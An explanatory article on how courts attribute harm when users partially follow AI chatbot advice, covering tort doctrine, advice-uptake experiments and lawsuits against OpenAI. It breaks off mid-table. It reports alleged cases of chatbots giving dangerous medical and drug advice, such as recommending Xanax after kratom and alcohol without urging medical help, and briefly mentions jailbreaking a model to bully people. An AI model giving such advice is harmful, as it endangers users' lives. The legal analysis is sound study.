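# Causal attribution of harm when users partially follow model advice

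## What partial following means, and what a claimant must prove

Causal attribution of harm means deciding how far a particular act, omission or product caused an injury. Courts do this in tort law, the branch of civil law under which an injured person can claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Attribution is harder when the injury came after advice from an AI model, because the person may have followed the advice only partially, acting on some of it and omitting, changing, delaying, adding to or extending the rest. The injury then results from both the model's advice and the person's own choices.

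In a hypothetical case, a car owner asks a chatbot how to lift a car to look at an oil leak. The chatbot gives the wrong jacking point, an unreinforced stretch of the sill. It also correctly tells the owner that, before reaching underneath, they should rest the car on axle stands, steel supports that hold it up if the jack fails. The owner puts the jack where the chatbot said to but has no stands and carries on without them. The car slips off the jack and crushes the owner's hand while the owner is reaching underneath.

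Uptake is the part of the advice that the user acted on, here the jacking point. The departure is the specific point at which the user's conduct differed from the advice, here not using stands. The flaw is the error, omission or missing warning that the claimant blames on the company. The owner has a claim only because the flaw lies in the uptake. If the owner had received the same bad answer but found the right jacking point in the handbook, then skipped the stands and suffered the same crushed hand, there would be almost no basis for a claim.

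### Six forms of partial following

Departures come in at least six forms. The illustrations are invented.

- Omitting a step: the car owner leaves out the axle stands.
- Changing a quantity: a gardener reads that one part weedkiller goes into fifty parts water, and mixes it one to ten.
- Stopping early or acting late: a patient whose instructions are to see a doctor if a fever lasts two days goes on the fifth.
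- Combining the advice with something else: a traveller takes the sleeping remedy that the model suggested on top of an allergy pill the model never heard about.
- Extending the advice beyond the question asked: a homeowner gets instructions for replacing a light switch and uses them on the cooker circuit.
- Acting on the advice while ignoring its warning: a hiker takes the suggested route and wades the river that the same answer said to avoid after rain.

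How the user departs from the advice affects the dispute that follows. If the user omits a step, the flaw in the advice can still have its full effect, as in the car example. A user who changes a quantity or extends the advice may end up doing something it never covered, and the company can then say that the dangerous instruction was the user's own. If the user ignores a warning, the company can use it as evidence, provided the warning was specific, such as "Use axle stands." A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is much weaker evidence, and Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, expected many users to dismiss such notices as boilerplate.

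Users will often mix these forms of partial following. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, put a mixed case to some of the 199 Americans they recruited as mock jurors. A man with a kidney condition receives a diet plan that a friend obtained from an AI system. The plan says that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor first. The friend suggests adding a weekly 24-hour fast. The man follows the diet and fasts without seeing a doctor, and ends up in hospital with kidney impairment and a $100,000 bill. His doctor testifies that the diet was safe and the medical tests point to the fast, so the injury came from the friend's addition and not from the advice he followed. The mock jurors put some fault on the AI system in 9.5% of their judgments of this story, compared with 37.1% and 39.6% in two other stories where the system's own behaviour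 had contributed to the loss. This is some evidence that lay people consider whether the advice did any harm, although these participants all held degrees and never deliberated as a jury.

### Four links to prove

Whatever legal theory the claimant chooses, the case depends on four questions of fact: what advice the model gave, which parts of it the user accepted, what the user did, and what caused the injury.

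A complete conversation log shows what advice the model gave, but it is much weaker evidence of uptake, meaning whether the owner acted because of that advice. The owner may have put the jack under the sill because of the answer, or because a neighbour had always done it that way. If the neighbour was the reason, the owner's conduct matched the model's wrong advice, but the advice did not influence it. Photographs and witnesses are more useful for establishing the owner's conduct as a whole, which includes the missing stands, the slope of the drive and the handbrake. An engineer is needed to determine what caused the injury, because a jack can slip from a weak sill, on soft ground, or after somebody leans on the car.

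A pending lawsuit shows that some links between advice and harm can be harder to prove than others. Bowen Wan, a woman with severe epilepsy, used ChatGPT's help to cut her dose of the seizure drug lamotrigine from 400 mg towards zero, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her parents are suing OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, alleging that the chatbot misled her. Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, so evidence of the advice should be plentiful. It will be harder to show which messages led to each cut in the dose and how much she actually took. It will be harder still to show that the lower dose caused her death, because people with epilepsy who keep taking their drugs can also die this way.

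### The legal terms

Negligence is the tort of causing harm through carelessness. The claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each as more likely than not. Some scholars count five elements because, according to UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia reference site, the word "cause" combines two distinct ideas, factual causation and proximate causation. The distinction matters when a user partially follows advice, since the user's departure from it can defeat one without defeating the other.

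Duty is the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards the person who was hurt. According to *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, presumes that people owe this duty except in exceptional cases. The presumption is harder to apply to advice, partly because American law protects speech. Henderson and colleagues cite a court that refused to hold a publisher liable for a mushroom encyclopedia that showed a deadly species as edible, but they also found courts that had allowed claims for careless misstatements leading to physical injury. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the chatbot company argued that the claimant had alleged no recognisable duty. According to AI Laws, the court took the view that a duty arises whenever conduct creates a generalised and foreseeable risk of harm to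 others.

Breach is a failure to take the care the duty requires. The car owner would have to identify something the company should have done but did not, such as testing the model's answers on vehicle repair or acting on earlier complaints. The wrong answer does not prove breach by itself, because even a careful company's model will sometimes be wrong.

A factual cause is a condition without which the harm would not have happened, though special rules apply when each of several causes was enough to produce the harm. Proximate cause, also called scope of liability, is the legal limit on which factual causes carry liability. Suppose the jack slips with nobody near the car, the owner walks to a shop for a better one, and a cyclist knocks the owner down on the way. The bad answer is a factual cause of the collision because the owner would otherwise have been at home. But a street collision is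 not one of the risks that make a wrong jacking point dangerous, so a court would almost certainly not hold the company liable for it.

An intervening act is an act by the user or a third party that comes after the defendant's conduct and helps to produce the harm, such as going under the car without axle stands. Most intervening acts leave the earlier actor liable, but a superseding cause relieves the earlier actor of liability altogether. Henderson and colleagues offer a candidate for a superseding cause that is far more extreme than working without stands. In their example, a person uses an elaborate prompt to break a model's safeguards, then connects the model to social media to bully vulnerable people.

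Comparative fault rules reduce or bar an injured person's recovery according to their own share of the fault. Under the simplest version, a claimant who bears 1% of the fault for a $100,000 loss recovers $99,000. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, which some American states still use, the same claimant recovers nothing.

Departing from advice is not automatically a fault. Nguyen and colleagues taught their mock jurors to find fault only if an act passed three tests: a reasonably careful party would have acted differently, the harm would probably not have happened without the act, and observers could foresee such harm from acts of that kind. In their practice problem, an identity thief steals a pensioner's benefits. Living to retirement age passes only the second test, so it is not a fault, while posting a Social Security number online passes all three. By the same reasoning, an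 owner who reads "do this on a dry day" and waits an extra week has not departed from the advice in a way that matters, but one who skips the stands is clearly careless.

### Negligence and product defect

The owner could also sue on the theory that the chatbot is a defective product. Unlike a negligence claim, this claim concerns the product's condition, including its design and warnings, rather than the company's conduct. Where strict product liability applies, the claimant need not prove that the company was careless, but must still prove that the defect caused the injury. The car owner would argue that a system has a defective design if it gives jacking points without first establishing the make of car.

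American courts have not settled whether a language model is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, and Henderson and colleagues found that aeronautical charts were the only kind of published information to which courts had applied strict liability. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) cite a 2023 California ruling that held that social media platforms are not products for the purposes of product liability, but let the negligence claims proceed. In March 2026 a jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent in a case about addiction, and found that the negligence was a substantial factor in the claimant's harm. In *Garcia* the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims went forward, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos.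 Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

In a negligence case, the missing stands are mainly evidence of the owner's carelessness, but in a product case the company will call the departure misuse. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026), written from a law firm's side, sets out the reply companies should expect: the company knew users would rely on the output and could have designed the system to slow down or qualify its advice, so the harm came from a design choice. This reply has some force in the car case, because a designer can predict that people without axle stands will ask how to lift cars, and the chatbot could have asked about stands before giving a jacking point.

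### Why the defendant is a company

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued or be legally at fault, and it owns nothing to pay damages with. The claim is therefore against the developer, which builds the model, or the deployer, which offers it to users. These are often the same firm. When they differ, as when Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on an OpenAI model, they can divide the risk by contract. Henderson and colleagues expected courts to treat a company that deploys a system as having produced its harmful output, even though nobody at the company chose the words.

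In the mock-jury experiment, 36% of participants assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself in at least one story. When the researchers ruled that out, participants often moved part of that share to the injured person or the human user instead of the company. Defendants might hope to exploit this tendency to blame the AI system, but California has closed off the most direct way of doing so. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of anyone else, including the user.

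### "The user did not do what it said"

Faced with the car owner, the company's lawyers will point to the missing stands. That single fact supports four different arguments.

| Legal concept | The argument from the missing stands | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Factual cause | Without stands, the car would have come down from the right jacking point too | The claim fails |
| Proximate cause | The danger of a wrong jacking point is a bent sill or a car dropping onto its stands, and this was a different harm | The claim fails |
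| Superseding cause | Reaching under an unsupported car was so reckless that it displaces the bad answer as the legal cause | The claim fails |
| Comparative fault | The owner was careless as well and should bear part of the loss | The award shrinks, or in some states disappears |

The factual-cause argument is a matter of arithmetic, because it depends on how often cars slip from each point. The arguments in rows two and three require a judgment about how far responsibility should reach, which may depend on how predictable the owner's shortcut was. A company that makes the comparative-fault argument concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that the flaw contributed. The burden of proof also shifts, because the owner must prove causation, while the company usually has to prove the owner's fault. California's basic negligence statute takes the injured person's conduct into account. It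 makes a careless person responsible for an injury except so far as the victim has "willfully or by want of ordinary care, brought the injury upon themselves" (California Legislature, 2025). A lawyer who makes all four arguments at once is asking for much more than the division of loss that the words "so far as" suggest.

Courts have rarely had to resolve these arguments for chatbots. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported that families were still contesting there in December whether the law can hold the developer responsible. The National Law Review observes that the claimants in those twelve cases allege psychological harm, which has nothing to do with hallucinated facts. The first important rulings on chatbots and causation may therefore involve facts quite unlike a wrong jacking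 point and a missing pair of stands.

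## How much of a model's advice people take up

Psychologists have long studied how far people in general move towards advice. An expert witness asked whether this particular car owner put the jack under the sill because of the chatbot's answer would probably start from their usual measure. That measure works well when the advice is a single number, but badly when the advice is a list of instructions that includes a warning, as the chatbot's answer was.

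### Weight of advice

The measure comes from judge-advisor experiments. The participant, called the judge, estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate of it, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the participant covered:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a gardener would have mixed one part weedkiller into 10 parts water without advice. A chatbot recommends 50 parts, and the gardener settles on 30. The weight of advice is (30 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10), or 0.5. A gardener who ignored the chatbot would score 0, and one who used its figure exactly would score 1.

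People usually stay closer to their own first answer than to the advice. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reported this in early experiments, and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as the typical mean weight on advice, which means moving 30% of the way towards it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Partial following is therefore the normal response to advice, at least when the advice is a number.

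These averages don't show how many people followed the advice partially. A mean of 0.3 could come from a group in which everybody moved 30% of the way towards the advice, or from one in which three people in ten adopted it outright and the other seven ignored it.

The formula also needs a first estimate, and few people write one down before they ask a chatbot. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. This happens, for example, when a chatbot advises a car owner to jack the car under the sill and the owner already planned to do so because a neighbour always had.

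Uptake is harder to measure for instructions, because there is no point halfway between using axle stands and not using them. Counting steps does not help much, because a car owner who follows three instructions out of four scores 75% whether they skipped the stands or a reminder to wear gloves. Warnings are harder still, since a hiker who stays out of a river after being warned about it may never have meant to wade.

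Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, stretched the idea to eleven numbers at once. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension pot among eleven products, with a small cash bonus that depended on how the portfolio performed in a simulation. Each participant then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, an aggressive one (A) or a conservative one (C), and could revise. The researchers placed every portfolio p on a line running from 0 at C to 1 at A:

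position = (A − C) · (p − C) ÷ |A − C|²

Each letter stands for a list of eleven percentages, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and |A − C|² is the sum of the squared differences between the two recommendations. After adjustment for where people started, the two groups finished 0.37 apart, so about 37% of the difference in the advice carried over to people's choices. Of all participants, 81% revised their choices, and 95% of those who revised moved towards the recommendation. They made about half of the suggested change and often made other changes that the AI had not suggested. Although people followed the advice only partly, those who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up carrying more risk.

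A short written rationale made no detectable difference in the pension experiment. A rationale may matter more when it is poor. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification in the experiments by Landes, Francis and Everett in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

### A step-by-step adherence record

The pension method works because all eleven numbers are shares of the same total. Jacking points and axle stands have no common unit, so a table is more useful than a score in the car owner's case. The table needs a row for each instruction or warning and a row for anything the owner added. In this version of the example, the answer also included an instruction to park on level ground, and the owner put a block of wood on top of the jack.

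| Instruction in the answer | Owner's plan beforehand | What the owner did | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park on level ground | Use the drive, which is nearly flat | Used the drive | Roughly matched, but not because of the answer |
| Put the jack under the middle of the sill (wrong) | None, which is why the owner asked | Put it there | Followed because of the answer |
| Rest the car on axle stands before reaching underneath | None, and owned no stands | Reached underneath without stands | Omitted |
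| No instruction | None | Put a block of wood on the jack | Added |

The record clearly shows that the flaw lies in something the owner did because of the answer. It also shows an omission and an addition that the company can argue about.

The owner's plan before getting the advice is the hardest thing to establish. It corresponds to the first estimate in the formula, and without it nobody can tell whether the owner took up the advice or would have done the same thing anyway. The opening message may help, since someone who asks where the jack goes probably had no place in mind, while someone who asks whether the middle of the sill is all right probably did.

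When the instruction marked "omitted" was a safety warning, a further note should record why the person didn't follow it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes models of warning compliance in which a person has to notice a warning, understand it and act on it. Of three owners who didn't use axle stands, one may never have scrolled down to the sentence about them, and another may have thought "stands" meant the jack. Only the third, who may have understood the warning and decided to ignore it, knowingly took the risk.

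### What people report following

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial of whether people follow a chatbot's advice in ordinary life. In the trial, 2,302 UK adults talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

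The researchers had told all participants to treat the advice with caution. The share who followed it did not vary detectably with the stakes, and even among people who called their problem very severe, 62% reported following it. Giving participants' personal details to the model raised the rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

These figures probably overstate how much advice people followed. Participants could answer only yes or no, so someone who took up the exercise plan but dropped the diet would presumably have counted as a follower. Nobody checked what participants did, and Luettgau and colleagues warn that some may have misremembered or given the answer that looked better. The hobby group's 59.5% is another reason to doubt the figures. Those chats also contained suggestions, but the rate is high for advice that people had not sought.

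People are poor judges of what influenced them. In a small survey of 52 people, Todkar asked how much the disclaimer on a passage had affected their opinion. The average rating was 3.40 out of 5 for passages with a disclaimer in bold at the end, and 3.12 for passages with no disclaimer.

Advice that people rate highly may not change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants rated the model's advice as much more convincing than the human advice. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due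 to chance. The advice may still have moved individuals in opposite directions, with the changes cancelling out in the averages. Five of those who received advice changed their planned donation by more than £50.

A claimant in a lawsuit can therefore be honest but wrong about having followed the advice. Participants in the UK trial were looking back two or three weeks and had nothing to gain from either answer, whereas a claimant may be looking back several years with damages at stake. Stated intentions are somewhat better evidence. In that trial, people who had meant to follow the advice were much more likely to report later that they had. But both statements came from the same person, so the finding does not establish that people did what they intended. A photograph of the jack under the sill is better evidence of what the car owner did than a message reading "thanks, doing that now", which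 shows only what the owner meant to do.

### Information lost in each direction

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to name the relevant conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches. The researchers had the transcripts and the participants' final answers, so they did not have to rely on recollection.

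Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and picked the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group did better than the model users at naming conditions and about as well at choosing what to do.

Some of the loss occurred because users gave the model incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out information the model needed, though in seven of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room while the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

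More information was lost between the models' replies and the users' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model, but users carried a correct suggestion into their final answer in at most about half of those conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

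A claimant who left out a symptom can argue in court that the model should have asked about it. If instead the model gave the right answer along with several wrong ones, the company can point to the correct advice in the log, and the claimant will reply that the model gave no usable sign of which suggestion to follow.

The trial ran in 2024, much better models have since replaced the three it tested, and the participants were not really ill. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether people using them would do any better. They also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and their scores on a given scenario predicted real users' scores weakly at best. So if an expert investigating an incident has a model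 play the car owner to find out what the owner would have done with a different answer, the result is weak evidence.

Lawsuits usually concern bad advice, but most of the advice in these trials was reasonable. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports how often people followed wrong advice, although its participants were physicians. When a model gave a wrong diagnosis in a standard answer, they followed it in 25.0% of cases if the explanation was correct and in 30.6% if the explanation was also wrong. When the model instead listed possible diagnoses, they followed its wrong top choice in 63.3% and 80.0% of cases, respectively. Developers partly control the format of an answer, and the list format here more than doubled how often physicians followed a wrong diagnosis.

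### Whether users heed warnings

There is little evidence that users act on warnings in chatbot answers. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged doubtful passages, such as overconfident claims or flattery, and followed the users for two weeks. Nearly all of them said they were more aware of the harms AI can do, but awareness alone did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in behaviour. Some of Todkar's respondents took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

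All these warnings concern how much to trust an answer. People may follow a specific instruction such as "Use axle stands" far more often, but neither experiment tested that.

### From an average to one user

If the company should have given a better answer, the owner's case depends partly on whether the owner would have followed it. Some courts presume that a person would have heeded a proper warning. Without that presumption, experimental averages can supply only a starting probability, before anyone looks at the evidence about this owner. A mean weight of advice cannot supply even that, because a mean of 0.5 does not imply that half of people follow the advice.

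The UK trial's 75% is a reasonable starting point for sound advice, though probably a high one for the reasons above. It gives odds of 3 to 1 that the owner would have followed the better answer. The next step is to multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the owner's actual conduct if they would have followed the better answer, divided by its probability if they would not have.

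The first complaint is that the chatbot should have given the correct jacking point. The owner put the jack exactly where the chatbot told them to. If 90% of people who would have followed a correct jacking point would do this, compared with 30% of everyone else (both figures are invented), the likelihood ratio is 3. This raises the odds that the owner would have followed a correct jacking point from 3:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%.

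Suppose the complaint is that the chatbot should have told the owner not to lift the car at all without stands. The owner read a milder instruction about stands and ignored it. Suppose also that 20% of people who would have obeyed the firmer warning would ignore the milder one, compared with 80% of people who would not have obeyed the firmer warning. Dividing 20% by 80% gives a ratio of one quarter, which lowers the odds that the owner would have obeyed the firmer warning from 3:1 to 3:4. That is a probability of 43%, below the "more likely than not" standard that a claimant must meet.

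| Better answer | Starting from 75% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The correct jacking point | 90% | 75% |
| A warning not to lift the car without stands | 43% | 20% |

Which complaint succeeds depends on the owner's own conduct and does not change when the prior is lowered to 50%. The adherence record therefore has to cover each step separately, because an overall finding that the owner "mostly followed" the advice would hide the difference between the two complaints.

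A user's background seems a weak basis for refining the prior. In the UK trial, younger people, religious believers and frequent chatbot users were more likely to report following advice. But these are correlations in self-reports, and a court is unlikely to welcome a claimant's religion as evidence of what they would have done. Confidence in one's own judgment looks more relevant. In the pension experiment, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio beat the AI's on both risk and return, but only 3% of the portfolios did. Those who were mistaken directed less of their revision towards the recommendation.

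The best evidence of how much advice a person would have followed is how they treated earlier answers. If the owner had used the chatbot for three previous repairs and followed its instructions exactly each time, that record predicts their behavior on the fourth far better than any average across users. If the owner had skipped the safety steps on all three, it is very hard to argue that one more warning would have changed what they did.

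## Whether the advice made a difference to the harm

Even if the car owner proves that they put the jack under the sill because of the chatbot's answer, they must still prove that the wrong answer made a difference to the injury. This is the question of factual cause, and courts usually decide it by imagining the same events without the defendant's wrongful conduct.

### The but-for test

Lawyers use the but-for test to decide whether conduct made a difference to a harm, and section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts adopts it. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court approved a trial judge's instruction to the jury that a defendant is not liable "if the harm would have happened anyway".

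The test is whether the harm would still have happened if only the flaw in the advice were removed, rather than the whole conversation. In the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, "conduct" means the culpable act or omission on which the claim rests. The car owner's case therefore has to be compared with one in which the chatbot gave the right jacking point and everything else stayed the same, including the sloping drive and the missing axle stands. If the car would have slipped from the right point too, the claim fails, even if the owner would have left the car alone had they never asked the chatbot.

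The missing stands may also be a but-for cause, because stands would probably have caught the car. The wrong jacking point and the missing stands can both be necessary for the harm, as a baseball example in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) illustrates. If a team wins 1–0 on a first-inning home run, the win resulted from the home run, although it also depended on good pitching. If the team wins 5–2, the same home run was not necessary.

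The owner does not have to rule out every other explanation. But according to California decisions collected by the Judicial Council of California, the judge must find for the company if the probabilities are evenly balanced.

### California's substantial-factor test

California juries, which may hear many of the claims against OpenAI, decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed in more than a remote or trivial way. This test is usually no easier to satisfy than the but-for test, because the standard instruction has an optional last sentence under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Leaving that sentence out can be a legal error.

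The California Supreme Court applied the but-for requirement to bad advice in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003). The founders of an audiobook company blamed their lawyers for a loss, and they had to prove that they would have avoided it if the lawyers had done their job properly. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to a chatbot's advice.

In California, even a very minor force counts as a "substantial factor" if it did cause the harm. The size of each party's contribution matters later, when the court divides the loss. A company might argue that a wrong jacking point was not "substantial" because it was a small matter next to reaching under an unsupported car, but California's courts have warned against this use of the word. The Massachusetts court in *Doull* found the phrase "substantial factor" so confusing that it stopped using it.

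### Several causes that were each enough

The but-for test gives an absurd result when two causes were each enough to do the damage. In the standard example, two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire was necessary, so under the test neither of the people who started them would be liable. Section 27 of the Restatement Third avoids this by treating each fire as a factual cause, and California makes the same exception for independent causes that operate at the same time.

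Such cases are very rare. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health law centre at Harvard, called the theory seldom used and reported that the Restatement's publisher was facing calls to drop it. But in *Major v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2017), a Californian appeal court extended the theory to cover three or more causes when some of them in combination would have been enough to cause the harm, which could matter when somebody mixes drugs.

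Cases in which a user follows flawed advice and skips a safeguard do not normally need this exception. If a user lifts a car at the bad jacking point a model recommended and is hurt while working under it without jack stands, the injury resulted from both mistakes together, and avoiding either one would have prevented it.

### Applying the test to each form

To apply the test to the examples of partial following, we have to assume a flaw in the advice. Both the examples and the flaws below are invented.

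| Departure | Assumed flaw | The flaw is a but-for cause if |
|---|---|---|
| The car owner leaves out the stands | Wrong jacking point | The car would have stayed up on the right point |
| The gardener reads 1:50 and mixes 1:10 | The safe mix was 1:200 | After reading 1:200, the gardener would have made a mix too weak to burn |
| The patient reads "two days" and waits until the fifth | A patient on chemotherapy should go at once | The patient would then have gone early enough for treatment to work |
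| The traveller adds an allergy pill | The chatbot did not ask about other medicines | The traveller would have mentioned the pill and then not combined the two |
| The homeowner uses light-switch instructions on the cooker circuit | No instruction to turn off the power | The homeowner would have turned off the cooker's power too |
| The hiker ignores the warning about the river | After rain, the answer should have given another route | The hiker would have taken the other route |

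The error in the answer may not have made a difference to the gardener's burns. The gardener made the mix five times stronger than the answer recommended, so a correct answer of 1:200 might have led to a mix of 1:40. If 1:40 would also have burned their skin, the error made no difference. The same is true if the gardener always mixes weedkiller at 1:10, regardless of advice. Similarly, a patient who goes three days late when told to wait two days may also go three days late when told to go at once.

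When a user applies advice to a different task, whether the advice made a difference to the harm depends on whether its flaw carried over. For example, a user might follow a chatbot's advice about a light switch while wiring a cooker, and get a shock. If the advice left out switching off the power, the omission could have contributed to the shock, because it is dangerous on any circuit. If the chatbot had instead mixed up two wires found only in light switches, that mistake could not have caused the shock.

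The cases most clearly in the company's favor are those in which the user skipped the flawed step. Suppose the chatbot gave the right jacking point but told the owner to put the stands under a weak part of the floor, where they would have given way. The owner used no stands, so correct instructions for placing them would not have prevented the harm.

A reasonable objection to this result is that the stands would have collapsed if the owner had used them as instructed, so the owner can say that leaving them out changed nothing either. An Alabama court faced a similar problem in *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), where a hire company had supplied a car with bad brakes and the driver may never have pressed them. The court held that the brakes were not the cause if the driver had not tried to use them. Scholars still disagree about such cases, and section 27 gives the injured person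 an argument. The Alabama approach seems better for advice, because advice can injure someone only through what people do in response to it.

### Advice as one reason among several

A company may also argue that someone who ignored half of an answer cannot have relied on the other half. The English Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). An investor lent money to a company after its directors misstated in the prospectus what the money was for. He also believed, through his own mistake, that the company's property secured the loan, and he admitted that he would not have lent otherwise. The court still held the directors liable because their misstatement had helped induce him to lend.

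Section 546 of the Restatement Second, the older American summary of tort law, has a similar rule for fraud. The victim's reliance must be a substantial factor in the decision that led to the loss, but it need not be the only or even the main one. The car owner can therefore count as having relied on the advice about the jacking point despite ignoring the sentence about stands.

Both rules come from fraud, where courts have less sympathy for the defendant, and a negligence claim will probably have to pass the but-for test as well. Suppose a neighbour had also recommended the sill. If the owner was hesitating and the chatbot's answer persuaded them, the answer was a but-for cause and the neighbour's influence is no defence. If the owner had already decided and only wanted reassurance, the answer was probably not a but-for cause. An owner who would have acted on either source alone could argue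 by analogy with the two fires, but that argument is much less certain to win compensation.

### Whether the user would have followed better advice

Every entry in the table's last column depends partly on what a person would have done with a better answer. This is usually harder to prove for a missing warning than for a wrong instruction that the person carried out, because the claimant will naturally testify that they would have obeyed the warning and nobody can check whether that is true.

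Many American states apply a heeding presumption in the claimant's favor, under which the court assumes that a person would have followed an adequate warning unless there is evidence to the contrary. New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted one in an asbestos case, *Coffman v. Keene Corp.* (1993). Montana's refused to that same year in *Riley v. American Honda Motor Co.*, reasoning that warnings are everywhere and people often ignore them or don't read them. Nevada's also refused, in *Rivera v. Philip Morris* (2009). California's appellate courts have not adopted the presumption for product warnings, so people suing OpenAI there will probably have to prove that an adequate warning would have been followed.

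Germany has a stronger presumption for investors. On 8 May 2012 its Federal Court of Justice ruled (XI ZR 262/10) that a bank that had not disclosed its commissions for selling an investment must prove that the investor would have bought it even with proper information. The court also abandoned an earlier rule that limited this presumption to cases where proper information would have left the investor with only one reasonable choice. The decision concerns a bank's duty to its customer, and extending it to a chatbot that gives advice on car repair would be a large step.

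Evidence of selective following can rebut either presumption, but the company needs more of it in Germany. In many American states that use the presumption, it no longer applies once the company produces enough evidence that the user would have ignored the warning, and the user must then prove causation in the ordinary way. The owner's failure to follow the milder instruction about stands could be enough to rebut the presumption if the owner claims that the chatbot should have given a firmer one. In Germany the company would have to persuade the court that the owner would have disregarded the firmer warning. In the 2012 decision, the court treated the investor's behaviour over comparable investments as relevant to such proof.

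A user's past behavior helps show whether they would have followed a warning only if the earlier situation was closely similar. A car owner who skips jack stands may still obey a warning that the car is about to fall. American evidence rules also generally exclude proof that a person is careless by nature but allow proof of a habit. Three earlier repairs without stands might qualify as a habit, but one would not.

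A claimant who argues that the chatbot should have refused to answer can sometimes avoid the question of whether the user would have obeyed a warning. The court then has to ask what the user would have done without any instructions.

### The Nelson case

A wrongful-death suit filed against OpenAI in May 2026 involves almost all of these difficulties. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, the anti-anxiety drug Xanax and kratom, a plant-based supplement. DoubleBlind's *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose* explains that Xanax depresses the central nervous system and that kratom can suppress breathing at higher doses. The details that follow are his parents' allegations, as reported in the press.

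PPC Land (2026) describes the final conversation. Nelson had taken a large dose of kratom and felt sick. ChatGPT recommended 0.25 to 0.5 mg of Xanax for the nausea and called this one of his "best moves right now". Earlier in the conversation, it had described mixing sedatives and benzodiazepines, the class of drugs that includes Xanax, as "how people stop breathing". He later had blurred vision and hiccups, which can be a sign of shallow breathing, but ChatGPT did not recommend medical help.

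His parents' lawyers, in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, call the recommended dose of Xanax lethal. Taken alone, 0.25 to 0.5 mg is an ordinary starting dose for anxiety, so any danger came from combining it with the other two substances. Whether Xanax was a factual cause of the death therefore depends on whether those two would have killed him without it.

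| What the medical evidence shows | Was Xanax a factual cause of the death? |
|---|---|
| He would have survived the alcohol and kratom without Xanax | Yes, under the but-for test |
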